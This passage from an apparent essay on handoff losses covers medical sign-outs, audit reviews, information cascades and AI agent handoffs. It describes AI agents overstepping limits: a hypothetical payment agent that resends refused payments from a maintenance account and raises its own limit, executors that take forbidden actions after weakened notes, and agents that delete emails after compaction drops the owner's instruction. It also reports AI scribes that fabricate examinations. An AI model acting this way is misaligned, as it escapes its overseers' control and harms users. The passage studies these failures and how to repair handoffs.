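Asking people how well a handoff went is even less informative. In the nursing study, neither nurse's rating correlated with how well the handoff covered the patient's problems. According to HealthManagement, the ratings correlated with how positive the nurses felt about each other. A receiver also can't easily report an omission, because she would already have to know about the missing fact.

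The recipient's memory also affects the count. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* reports a trial that tested emergency doctors' recall 15 minutes after a handoff. It found only a moderate correlation (0.39) between the number of key facts the doctors had received and the number they remembered. A count of lost facts based on recall therefore includes both facts the recipient never received and facts she received but forgot.

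### Waiting for something to go wrong

The most convincing evidence of loss is an omission that later turned out to matter. Horwitz and colleagues also used their recordings to look for such omissions. AHRQ PSNet's summary of the work, *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care*, reports that missing information may have contributed to delays in diagnosis and treatment, near misses and repeated work.

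But few hospitals have recordings to go back to. Horwitz told Medical Xpress (2008) that such problems are extremely difficult to find in charts or billing data. Doctors write down what they did, so it makes sense that a fact they never knew would be missing from the chart.

Tracing failures also misses every omission that happened to do no harm, such as a penicillin allergy left out of the notes on a night when nobody prescribes penicillin. In the payment case, the first three reviewers could all have left the retries out of their notes, and a count of failures would have been zero until the fourth day.

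Another method counts the questions that come up instead of the harm. Relias Media's *Is Written Sign-Out Sufficient for Attending Hospitalists?* describes a survey of fully trained hospital doctors who covered patients overnight with only a written sign-out. The doctors used the note for about three-quarters of the enquiries they received, but it was enough to answer fewer than a third of those. The study was small, short and limited to one hospital, but it comes closer than the others to measuring whether a note is sufficient, because it counted questions that somebody needed to answer.

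### Denominators and weights

AHRQ's handbook cites one study in which nurses' shift reports had an omission rate of 12%, and another that found errors in 67% of doctors' sign-out sheets, including missing allergies and weights. The nurses and doctors could be equally careful, since the first figure is a share of facts and the second is a share of sheets. If a sheet should contain nine facts and each has an independent 12% chance of being left out, then 1 − 0.88⁹, or 68%, of sheets will lack at least one.

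Counting per sheet or per handoff also leaves out patients who were never handed over. In *Clinical handover communication at maternity shift changes and women's safety in Banjul*, a study of three Gambian hospitals, staff handed over 666 women at the observed shift changes and never mentioned another 179, or 21% of those on the wards. An audit of only the 666 handovers could have found no omissions.

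Weighting facts by importance can change the result just as much. Suppose a patient has 20 relevant facts, one of them a severe allergy. One doctor's note omits four minor facts and keeps 80% of the total, while another's omits only the allergy and keeps 95%. If the allergy counts ten times as much as any other fact, the first note now ranks higher, with 25 out of 29 (86%) against 19 out of 29 (66%) for the second.

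Omissions can be weighted by importance, but judgments of importance aren't very stable. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). With a written grading guide, agreement between two models rose to 0.66, though part of the rise may come from using a different pair of models and a different set of details. A count that gives extra weight to serious omissions is more useful than a plain count, but only if the report includes the grading guide.

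### A field name that never reached the coder

Handoffs between AI agents are easier to audit, because every word is in a file. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can build AI agents for businesses, such as one that reviews contracts. In its setup, a lead agent interviews a simulated client and passes the programming to a sub-agent, which sees only the lead agent's written instructions and any files already in the workspace.

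Some of the finished agents have to read attached documents, whose contents always arrive in a field called "file_data". The lead agent has this name in its instructions, but in one build it told the sub-agent only that the document text would be somewhere in the input. The sub-agent guessed three other names for the field, so the resulting program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

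Srivastava and colleagues chose field names because a name is either in the text or not, which avoids the disputes about coverage that arise in hospital studies. They counted a failure as a handoff loss only if the lead agent had the name but left it out of all its instructions. They recorded a different cause if the lead agent had never obtained a required name from the client, or if the sub-agent had the name and still made a mistake.

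They found handoff losses in 29 of 292 builds. All 29 involved attachments, and 24 came from the contract-review task.

| Denominator | Handoff losses |
|---|---|
| All builds | 29 of 292 (9.9%) |
| Builds for tasks with attachments | 29 of 126 (23.0%) |
| Builds that broke the required format | 29 of 54 (53.7%) |
| Builds for contract review | 24 of 42 (57.1%) |

Both percentages are correct, but the 23% is more informative about the risk that a sub-agent doesn't get a detail it needs. The 9.9% is calculated from a larger total, which includes many builds with no attachment to lose.

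Contract-review builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the others. The missing name probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because weaker models lost it more often and would likely have scored lower anyway. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 builds each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it 4 times in 18, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it 8 times, the most of any model. Better models therefore seem to write better instructions, at least about a detail this definite.

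The true rate of loss is likely higher, because the audit looked only at field names. A lead agent can also fail to pass on the client's answers or the rules of the business, which are closer to what a reviewer's note has to include and much harder to count.

### AI summaries of patient records

Hospitals now use language models to summarise charts and to draft notes from recorded consultations. The reviews of 2025 and 2026 generally find that omissions outnumber fabrications. Lin and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians checked 147 AI-written chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions and only 5 fabrications. In another, 47% of emergency-department summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, contained omissions and 42% contained fabrications. The first review counted errors and the second counted summaries with at least one error, so their figures are hard to compare. Fox and colleagues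 cite three audits of AI-written consultation notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

Fabrication still occurs, though. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. They verified at least one failure in 31% of the 565 notes. The largest group of failures was missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication. Two of the three products also produced notes of telephone calls that described physical examinations, which could not have taken place.

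A test by Lin and colleagues suggests that clinicians who just read a summary find only a fraction of what is missing. They trained a model on which sentences doctors had included in past summaries, then used it to rank the sentences of a new record by importance. A second model checked whether an AI-written summary covered the top 100. For each of 25 hospital stays, two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked sentences that the summary seemed to lack. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as real omissions.

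That is about 18 times the 0.3 omissions per summary in the review of 147 charts. The ratio doesn't mean much, because the summaries came from different systems and the records may have differed in length. But it is at least plausible that doctors agree a fact is missing much more readily when someone shows it to them. The count also depends on how the candidates are picked. When a language model without that training ranked the sentences, the doctors confirmed only 3.3 of its ten. The real total is unknown because the doctors never looked past the tenth sentence.

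A detector that learns from doctors' past choices will learn that a fact is unimportant if doctors habitually leave it out. Doctors' notes are also an imperfect standard in other ways. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in the first collection and 7.1 in the second, and more than half of those in the first were missing facts. It is hard to tell from the AI figures alone whether a person would have left out less, even though the figures look bad.

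### Why readers miss a gap

In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch, and they put about 8 under the seventh.

Other participants got the same diagram with three of the branches removed, including the ignition and starting systems. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the number of failures assigned there should have risen to about 47, but it rose only to 14. Participants spread most of the missing failures over the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

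Some of this may be reasonable, since a person could count a starter fault as a battery fault if the diagram offers nothing closer. But most adults know that cars have ignition systems, and the gap still didn't strike them. Someone reading a note about an unfamiliar patient, or an agent's week of payments, has even less to go on. A tidy note with a heading for everything its writer thought of may look complete for the same reason. (Judges in one of Ought's later trials also overlooked missing evidence.)

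Language models have had a similar problem, even when given the original. For *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed software changes. They gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. Their score, F1, combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes.

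Models can easily spot lines that have been added to a text. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of removing some, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on software. When lines were removed, the models did worse if fewer were missing. This is a problem for oversight, because a note may lack only one thing that matters.

Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss gaps because their architecture relates pieces of text to one another, and a gap has no text to relate. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 36% on average. The increase fits their explanation, but the placeholder also turns the task into searching for a marker.

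These scores are old. AbsenceBench's leaderboard still lists only the original 14 models, all several generations behind current models. An agent today could also find every missing line by running an ordinary file-comparison program. That wouldn't work for a clinical note, because its lines don't correspond to lines in the conversation it came from.

In 2026, Fox and colleagues tested how well AI judges detect errors in clinical notes, including missing facts. They built 500 pairs of notes, with a single error in one note of each pair, and gave the judges the transcript of the consultation. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, this happened 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Rewording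 the instructions or taking a vote among several judgements didn't fix the problem.

It helped more to have the judge first list the facts that the transcript established and then look for each one in the note, instead of searching directly for what was missing. A single prompt that did this caught 37% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6% of the clean ones. A longer procedure that checked each fact separately caught 25% and falsely flagged 3%. Both missed most of the omissions, especially when a second mention of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note.

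People may be better than the models at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. However, those doctors were reviewing notes for mistakes, while Horwitz's junior doctors were working through a list of patients.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, also start from the source. They change one fact, such as a date or an amount, leave the summary alone, and measure how much the change lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall much more if the summary contains the fact than if it leaves it out. They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries and consider it a useful signal, but wording affects the result too much for it to give a reliable probability that a fact is covered.

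All of these methods require the original log. A new reviewer who has only the note can't list the facts in the log, so someone with access to it has to do the checking, preferably before the note's writer goes home.

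## Conclusions passed on without their evidence

A note can cover every topic the next reviewer needs without giving her the evidence to judge its conclusions. If the first reviewer of the payment agent sums up the two retries as "account use normal", that conclusion may be right, but the next reviewer can't tell what it was based on or how sure her colleague was.

March and Simon (1993) describe "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. It occurs when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and then passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence.

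Uncertainty absorption, in which a note gives a conclusion without its evidence, is harder to catch than an omission for an auditor who checks notes against a list of topics. The auditor would notice if a reviewer forgot to mention account use, but would mark "account use normal" as complete, even though the note gives the reader nothing to check it against.

This kind of loss is nearly standard among AI agents. One agent usually hands the next a finished product, such as a search query or a command. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that very different states of belief can lead to the same product. An agent that is sure what a user meant may send the same command as one that barely prefers one reading to another, and the receiving agent has no reason to treat the two cases differently. The paper proposes sending some measure of the doubt along with the command, so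 that the next agent can decide when to ask for clarification, retry or verify.

### A chain that stops learning

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models a long line of people who decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new crop, and pass on only their decisions. The same mathematics applies to reviewers who must each call an AI agent "safe" or "unsafe".

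Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Each reviewer has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. She also sees every earlier verdict, but none of the evidence behind it. If the two answers then seem equally likely, she flips a coin.

The first reviewer has only her own evidence, so she follows it and is right 70% of the time.

The second reviewer can work out what the first one saw. If his own evidence agrees, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he flips a coin. His verdict is also right 70% of the time, so knowing his colleague's verdict has not made him more accurate.

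If the first two reviewers disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. If both wrote "safe", she puts the probability of "safe" at 75%, because the second may have flipped a coin. If her own evidence points to "unsafe", the probability falls to 57%. That is still more than half, so she writes "safe" whatever she has seen.

From this point on, the verdicts carry no new information. The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have written "safe" whatever her own evidence showed, so he is in the same position and also writes "safe", as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade. Even if the fiftieth reviewer reads 49 identical verdicts, they give him no more evidence than the first two.

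After two reviewers, the chance that both verdicts are right is 0.7 × 1.7 / 2, or 59.5%. The chance that both are wrong is 19.5%, and the chance that they differ is 21%. When they differ, the next two reviewers start again with the same odds. The chance that the chain eventually settles on the right verdict is therefore 0.595 / (1 − 0.21), or about 75%. In the other 25% of cases, it settles on the wrong one.

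The reviewers would do much better if they put their evidence on the table and took a majority vote:

| Arrangement | Chance of the right verdict |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% |
| Endless chain, verdicts only, coin flip when torn | 75% |
| Three reviewers' evidence, pooled | 78% |
| Endless chain, verdicts only, own evidence when torn | 84% |
| Eleven reviewers' evidence, pooled | 92% |

Three people who share what they saw are more likely to reach the right verdict than an endless line of people who share only their verdicts and choose at random when undecided. Everyone in the line gives the verdict most likely to be right given what she knows, so the difference doesn't come from carelessness or eagerness to conform.

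### What drives the result

The table's fourth row shows that the chain's accuracy rises from 75% to 84% if a reviewer to whom both answers seem equally likely reports the one her own evidence suggests, instead of flipping a coin. This makes her no less likely to be right, and it lets the next reviewer see which way her evidence pointed.

The coarseness of the verdicts matters more. A third reviewer whose evidence agrees with two earlier "safe" verdicts is 88% sure, and one whose evidence disagrees is 57% sure, but both write "safe". If reviewers wrote down the percentage instead, the fourth could work out what each earlier reviewer had seen. Each reviewer's evidence would keep adding to what later reviewers knew, and the eleventh would be right 92% of the time, the same as if he had seen all the evidence himself. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a more general result: when people can choose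 from a continuous range of actions instead of two, behaviour generally converges on the right one.

The model also assumes that everyone's evidence is equally good, and small departures from this can have large effects. Suppose the first reviewer is right 71% of the time and all the others 70%, and everyone knows it. The second reviewer then does best to copy the first, and so does everyone else, so the whole chain is right 71% of the time. If the first reviewer is right only 69% of the time, the second follows his own evidence, the third can infer that evidence from his verdict, and a long chain ends up right about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be desirable for the least accurate people to decide first, though they find it hard to see how such an order would arise by itself.

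Real reviewers also don't calculate this way. Some put too much weight on their own evidence, so their verdicts would keep adding information further down the chain. Others may count 49 matching verdicts as 49 independent opinions, which would make a wrong verdict look almost certainly right. The 75% is better treated as a demonstration that good reasoning alone doesn't protect a chain from error than as a forecast for any hospital or company.

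A cascade is easy to break because little evidence supports it. One public fact slightly weaker than a single reviewer's private evidence is enough to make people consult their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when each person's evidence is right 75% of the time and none of it is public, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one piece of evidence becomes public, and to 98% with an average of ten. So a relay might not need to attach evidence to every note. Occasionally showing all later reviewers a piece of the raw record could recover much of the loss, provided the pieces are independent of one another.

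### Evidence chosen by someone who has already decided

Auditors pass on their evidence with their verdict, which seems a good way to avoid a cascade, but the people who prepare the file have often made up their minds before the partner who makes the final decision opens it. Kent, Arnold and Schmee describe the traditional sequence. Junior staff carry out a procedure, document the evidence in working papers, reach a conclusion, and pass the papers to a senior. The senior reviews them and sends them on to a manager, and then they go to the partner.

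Ricchiute (1999), in *The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation*, examines how a senior's decision affects the working papers and then the partner's decision. The two experiments in *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998) suggest how such an effect could arise. Seniors first decided whether there was substantial doubt that a client could stay in business, then documented the evidence. Partners made the final decision from what the seniors had filed. The seniors' decisions biased which pieces of evidence they later recognised, and the order in which they arranged the evidence changed what the partners decided.

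The effect of order is more worrying for oversight than the effect of biased memory. Biased memory produces omissions, which somebody could find by going back to the client's books. But even when a file contains every relevant fact, the order of those facts can bias the reader towards the writer's conclusion.

An obvious remedy is to make the writer give both sides. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, tested this on auditors who were judging a company's control environment, meaning the general conditions that make fraud easier or harder. One group wrote a supporting memo, which justifies the writer's judgement, another wrote a balanced memo, and a third listed the important positive and negative evidence for each component of the control environment. The form of the memo affected the judgements of both the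 writers and the auditors who reviewed their work.

The component memo made things worse, even though it sounds the most careful. Compared with the other two groups, auditors who used the unrestricted version thought the controls were more likely to prevent fraud, but the case came from a real client that had experienced fraud.

Agoglia and colleagues attribute this to the mix of evidence. Most facts about most companies are reassuring, even when there is fraud, so a writer who works through each component gives more attention to the reassuring facts. The payment agent's log would create the same problem. A thorough list of evidence for and against the agent on day one could set 298 ordinary commands against two retries, which would look like a strong case for leaving the agent alone.

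Adding evidence to a verdict helps only if the verdict depends on that evidence. How the review is done also matters. Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2006), in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, found that review format affects the reviewer's judgement by changing how well the preparer documents the work.

### Labels that stick

Doctors use the term "diagnostic momentum" for the tendency of a tentative diagnosis to gain certainty as it passes from one clinician to the next, without any new evidence. For example, an ambulance crew mentions a possible panic attack, the emergency doctor writes "panic attack", and by the evening the ward is treating a patient with an anxiety disorder. Nobody has lied, but the doctor's note left out the word "possible", and nobody can say what evidence justified that.

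The cascade model suggests why later doctors might go along with such a label, but it isn't evidence that they do. *Disparities in Documentation* (2025) reports a related finding about descriptions of a patient's character rather than diagnoses. Negative descriptions were twice as likely as positive ones to persist in the notes of later visits. This shows that some labels last, but not that they gain certainty. Some of the difference may also be reasonable, since a doctor has more reason to repeat that a patient misses his medication than that he is polite.

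There is better evidence that a label changes what the next reader does. Researchers at a large American academic medical centre randomly gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man in severe pain from sickle cell disease. The medical information was identical, but in one note he "still has 10/10 pain", and in the other he was "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". The second note also described him as refusing his oxygen mask rather than not tolerating it, and added unflattering details such as hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's.

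Readers of the neutral note averaged 25.1 on a scale of attitude towards the patient that ran from 7 to 35, while readers of the stigmatising note averaged 20.3. The junior doctors, a little under half of the group, also chose his pain treatment. The intensity of the treatment they chose, on a scale from 2 to 7, averaged 5.3 after the neutral note and 4.7 after the stigmatising one.

Many readers noticed the negative attitude in the stigmatising note. Only 45% of those who read it thought its writer had a neutral or positive attitude towards the patient, compared with 88% of those who read the neutral note. As a group, the stigmatising note's readers still treated his pain less aggressively. The two notes differed in about twenty points of wording and detail, so the effect of an ordinary chart is probably smaller.

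The next doctor can reasonably take a colleague's doubts seriously, because she has met the patient. If she has a reason to think he is exaggerating, the next doctor should know it. But the word "insisting" is an example of uncertainty absorption, because it conveys her doubt without the reason for it. The next doctor can't tell whether the doubt is well founded or a prejudice.

Such wording also affects AI models. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine models notes on patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They added up to 21 stigmatising phrases to each note without changing the clinical facts, and scored the treatment each model chose from 0 for the least responsive option to 100 for the most comprehensive. All nine models tended towards less intensive care when the notes contained such phrases. One such sentence was enough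 to shift the choices, and more sentences shifted them further. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's account had the largest effect.

Huang and colleagues ran the main tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its minimum, so the results may overstate the problem for models as people now use them. More reasoning reduced the bias in the worst-affected models but didn't remove it. Asking a model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well. Huang and colleagues think models respond to non-neutral wording without being good at identifying it, which would make a note hard to clean up once it is written.

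A label can also make people less likely to remember facts that the note does contain. AONL's *Study*, a news item from an American organisation of nurse leaders, describes an experiment in which clinicians heard either a neutral or a biased version of short recorded handoffs. Those who heard the biased version were less likely to remember key details about the patient's health.

Estimates of how common such language is differ widely between studies. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found it in 1 of every 40 hospital admission notes, using a short list of well-documented stigmatizing words about diabetes, drug use and chronic pain. That figure is almost certainly too low, because a word list misses ordinary words used sceptically, such as "insists". *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites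 a large study that put the rate at 43% to 59%, depending on the type of note, but this may include a good deal of language that would not change anybody's treatment.

### The case for passing on conclusions

Uncertainty absorption also makes it possible to divide work. If each of the five reviewers of the payment agent had to reconsider all the evidence so far, the second would read two days of logs and the fifth would read five. Together they would read 15 days of logs to cover five, so the company might as well give the whole job to one person.

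In the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory, as Grothe-Hammer (2022) explains it in *The Communicative Constitution of the World*, an organisation is a system of decisions in which people accept earlier decisions as the premises of later ones. Rejecting a decision inside an organisation takes another decision, whereas elsewhere people can simply ignore it. Most decisions in an organisation therefore stand, and others can build on them. A surgeon, for example, can operate without re-examining every laboratory result. Grothe-Hammer argues that work as complex as modern medicine or air travel would otherwise be impossible.

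It seems right that reviewers must accept most verdicts without checking them, but this doesn't justify making the verdicts impossible to check. The surgeon relies on the laboratory's result, but she can see the measured value beside the normal range and order the test again if the value doesn't fit her patient.

By Luhmann's definition, a decision always communicates that there were alternatives, as in "candidate A and not candidate B". A reviewer who writes "account use normal" hides that she made a decision. If she writes "I treated the two retries as routine", the next reviewer can still build on her decision, but he also knows that she made one and could reopen it.

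### What lets a reader disagree

A reader needs the evidence behind a verdict to disagree with it. When the agent raises its own payment limit on day four, the fourth reviewer can't reinterpret its earlier behavior from the word "normal" alone.

The next reviewer also needs to know how sure the writer was. The cascade model shows that reviewers can keep learning from each other's notes when those notes give a percentage, even where bare verdicts would stop the learning. But this works only if each reviewer's evidence is independent. Suppose the second reviewer is 80% sure that the agent is safe, mainly because the first one was. A third reviewer who reads both notes may count the same evidence twice. The second reviewer can prevent this by saying how much of her confidence comes from her own checks and how much from the first note.

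Finally, a note can leave out what the writer didn't check. A reviewer might write "No improper commands found" after reading all 300 commands or after sampling 30 of them. If two of the 300 are improper, a random sample of 30 will miss both 81% of the time. Unless the next reviewer knows that it was a sample, she will probably assume that her colleague read everything and not see how weak the verdict is.

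All this need not take much space. The first reviewer could have written:

"The agent's use of the maintenance account is probably normal, and I'm about 80% sure of that from today's log alone. The system refused two payments, and the agent resent them from that account. I read every command but didn't ask finance whether the agent may use the account."

That note is about forty words long, compared with three for "account use normal", and it leaves out the other 298 commands, which have no bearing on the doubt. The fourth reviewer could now disagree with it and would know whom to ask.

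Choosing the deciding evidence honestly is the hard part. The audit experiments suggest that reviewers remember the facts differently once they have reached a verdict, so it would probably help if they first wrote down the facts that don't fit it and left the conclusion until last.

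## Warnings that stay in the note but stop binding

A finding is binding if it forbids some action until a stated condition is met. It can lose this status when one reviewer passes it to the next, even if she includes her evidence and doubts. The next reviewer may then proceed as if the action were allowed.

Sun and colleagues break a binding finding into four parts: the stop, the unmet condition, the person or body who can lift the stop, and what the next worker may do meanwhile. For the payment agent, the stop is that it must not use the maintenance account. The condition is confirmation that it may, and only the finance department can give it. Meanwhile, the agent can pay invoices from its own account and set aside any that the system refuses.

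Problems arise if the note loses any of the four parts. If nobody knows the condition for lifting the stop, it either lasts forever or ends when somebody gets tired of it. If the note doesn't name finance, the next reviewer may think she can give permission herself. Without a permitted alternative, she has to choose between halting the payments and ignoring the stop, and with suppliers waiting she may well ignore it. If the note omits the stop itself, the other three parts are only a reminder.

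"Finance to confirm account use" is a reminder of this kind, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in it. Sun and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a reader can still learn of the problem from the note and whether the problem still limits what the reader may do.

### Missing approvals

They tested this on invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company. Each task had a goal, an obstacle such as a missing approval, and a fixed list of possible actions, some of them forbidden. One model call reviewed the task with the full policy in view. A second wrote the handoff note. A third, the executor, chose an action after reading the note, the goal and the list, but not the policy. In all 1,296 episodes, run across six model configurations, the first call had correctly found the obstacle.

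Sun and colleagues compared notes that stated the obstacle directly with notes written under various pressures. They counted a note as weakened if it turned the obstacle into a caveat, put it off, or left out what a reader would need to act on it.

| What shaped the note | Note weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement of the obstacle | 0% | 0% |
| Leaving the approval to another party | 76.7% | 60.8% |
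| Compression over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitting the obstacle into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Citing an earlier, similar case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compression that keeps a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

In one example of compression, an approval for one ticket was applied to a copy of that ticket because the note no longer included the warning that the approval didn't transfer. In an example of leaving the matter to another party, an old memory note was treated as authorisation, and the duty to get a real approval passed to the executor without being assigned to anyone by name.

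Compression over several steps damaged nearly every note but led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to someone else. The two columns can differ because the first describes the note, while the second also depends on what the reader does with it. An executor whose note has lost the stop may still pick a safe action from its list. The compressed notes had lost the stop in 86% of cases but the permitted alternative in only 54%, so many readers could still see a safe option.

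A note that leaves approval to another party probably does more harm because it gives the reader a reason to go ahead. A separate comparison of compression styles fits this explanation. Three of the styles weakened every note, yet their rates of forbidden actions ranged from 54% to 83%. In the two styles with the highest rates, the notes also conveyed a consensus in favour of delivering. Those two styles simulated more steps as well, so the consensus may not be the only cause.

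Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the note as authoritative, to stop at an explicit obstacle and to continue past a caveat. An executor that read "formality" in the note and sent the document was more or less following those instructions. The 60.8% is therefore better evidence about the notes than about how reckless AI agents are.

### Repairing the note and checking the action

To find out which part matters most, Sun and colleagues put the parts back one at a time, with 64 episodes for each version.

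| Parts restored to the note | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| The unmet condition | 73.4% |
| Who can lift the stop | 21.9% |
| The permitted alternative | 10.9% |
| The stop | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Telling the executor which approval was missing hardly helped, but telling it to stop worked every time. This doesn't make the other three parts dispensable, because each episode ended after one action and nobody had to decide whether to lift the stop. A reader needs the condition and the name to make that decision.

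A second test ran each of 64 damaged notes through two executor set-ups. Given the damaged notes, the executor recognised the obstacle 6.2% of the time and chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring all four parts raised recognition to 99.2% and cut forbidden actions to zero. The repair also changed the action that the note recommended, but this change was not needed to eliminate forbidden actions. They also fell to zero when Sun and colleagues left the recommendation alone and restored everything except the permitted alternative.

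They then tried leaving the notes damaged and instructing the executor to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the notes still counted as weakened.

This handoff turned out well, but the next reader may get the same note without the instruction. Suppose the second reviewer of the payment agent reads "finance to confirm account use" and rings finance to be safe. Nothing goes wrong, but the third reviewer reads the same words, assumes they describe a routine task, and doesn't ring. An instruction to check authorisation takes little effort and seems worth adding, but it has to reach every reader, whereas a repaired note contains the warning.

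The percentages don't show how often agents in real use write such notes, because the tasks were synthetic and Sun and colleagues deliberately created the pressures on the notes. In the conditions with several steps, one model wrote the whole sequence in a single response, which only roughly approximates several agents working in turn. The scoring combined the note-writing model's own labels with text matching. A panel of five AI judges agreed with this scoring on 93% of a sample of notes overall, but on only 65% when judging whether the note named who could lift the stop.

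Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on did so in 58% of episodes. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

### Standing instructions and compaction

An instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" is also binding and has to last for the whole job, but every compaction puts it at risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* after a widely reported incident in which an agent rapidly deleted emails from its owner's inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting.

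In one experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, was asked to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its history was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it received a scripted message, such as "continue", that told it to go on but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In one of those 30, the summary described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam rather than suggesting deletions.

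The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the instruction was missing, compared with 2 of the 25 where it remained. Most of this loss is omission rather than a weakened warning. But when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so it did not always follow the instruction even when it could see it.

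Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept an average of 17% of the instructions that Wang and colleagues had inserted. This figure may exaggerate the problem, since they put many of the instructions in long histories assembled from separate conversations, where an instruction could look like a stray remark. They also tested 126 constraints that people had written into real software requests, and no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. Instructions about how to reach a result fared worst of the five types they tested.

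Newer and larger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of early 2026 to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't write a derivative of the original or a wrapper around it. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing after ten rounds of summarising.

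Yet for the two models with million-token windows, frequent compaction barely affected how well they did the tasks. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can reread its work on disk, whereas the rules appeared only in the opening message. In real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction was about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as it was to drop descriptions of what to build. So a bad handoff can go unnoticed here too, because a benchmark score based only on the finished program does not show whether a rule was lost.

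*Governance Decay* (2026) tests whether models break policies because of the summary or because they grow careless late in a long job. None of the models it covers broke a policy that was in full view, but after one compaction they broke it 30% of the time overall. One of them, GLM, obeyed the policy throughout an uncompressed history. It broke the policy 60% of the time when given a summary that left the policy out, and never when the policy was restored to the same summary. GLM had looked safer than other models mainly because it wrote better summaries. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the policy 53% of the time.

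Wang and colleagues preserve instructions by using a small model separate from the summariser. It reads each user message, copies any standing instruction onto a list, and attaches the list to every summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions. On two-choice questions about what to do next, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. The list only covers what users say, so it would not include a restriction that a reviewer discovers halfway through the work, such as the payment agent's need for confirmation from finance.

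### Continental Express Flight 2574

Two well-documented accidents show how people lose track of a stop at a shift change. On 11 September 1991, a Continental Express commuter plane broke up over Eagle Lake, Texas, killing all 14 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the cause to work that mechanics had left unfinished the night before. Its report, *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992), reconstructs that evening almost hour by hour.

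The evening shift had started replacing the de-icing boots, the strips that shed ice from the leading edge, or front, of the tailplane. To change a boot, mechanics have to remove the whole leading edge on that side, which is fixed with about 47 screws on top and 47 underneath. An inspector who had volunteered to help took out the top screws on the right, then the ones on the left. The evening shift did no more work on the left side, where the bottom screws still held the leading edge in place. Nobody on the ground, 20 feet below, could see the empty holes.

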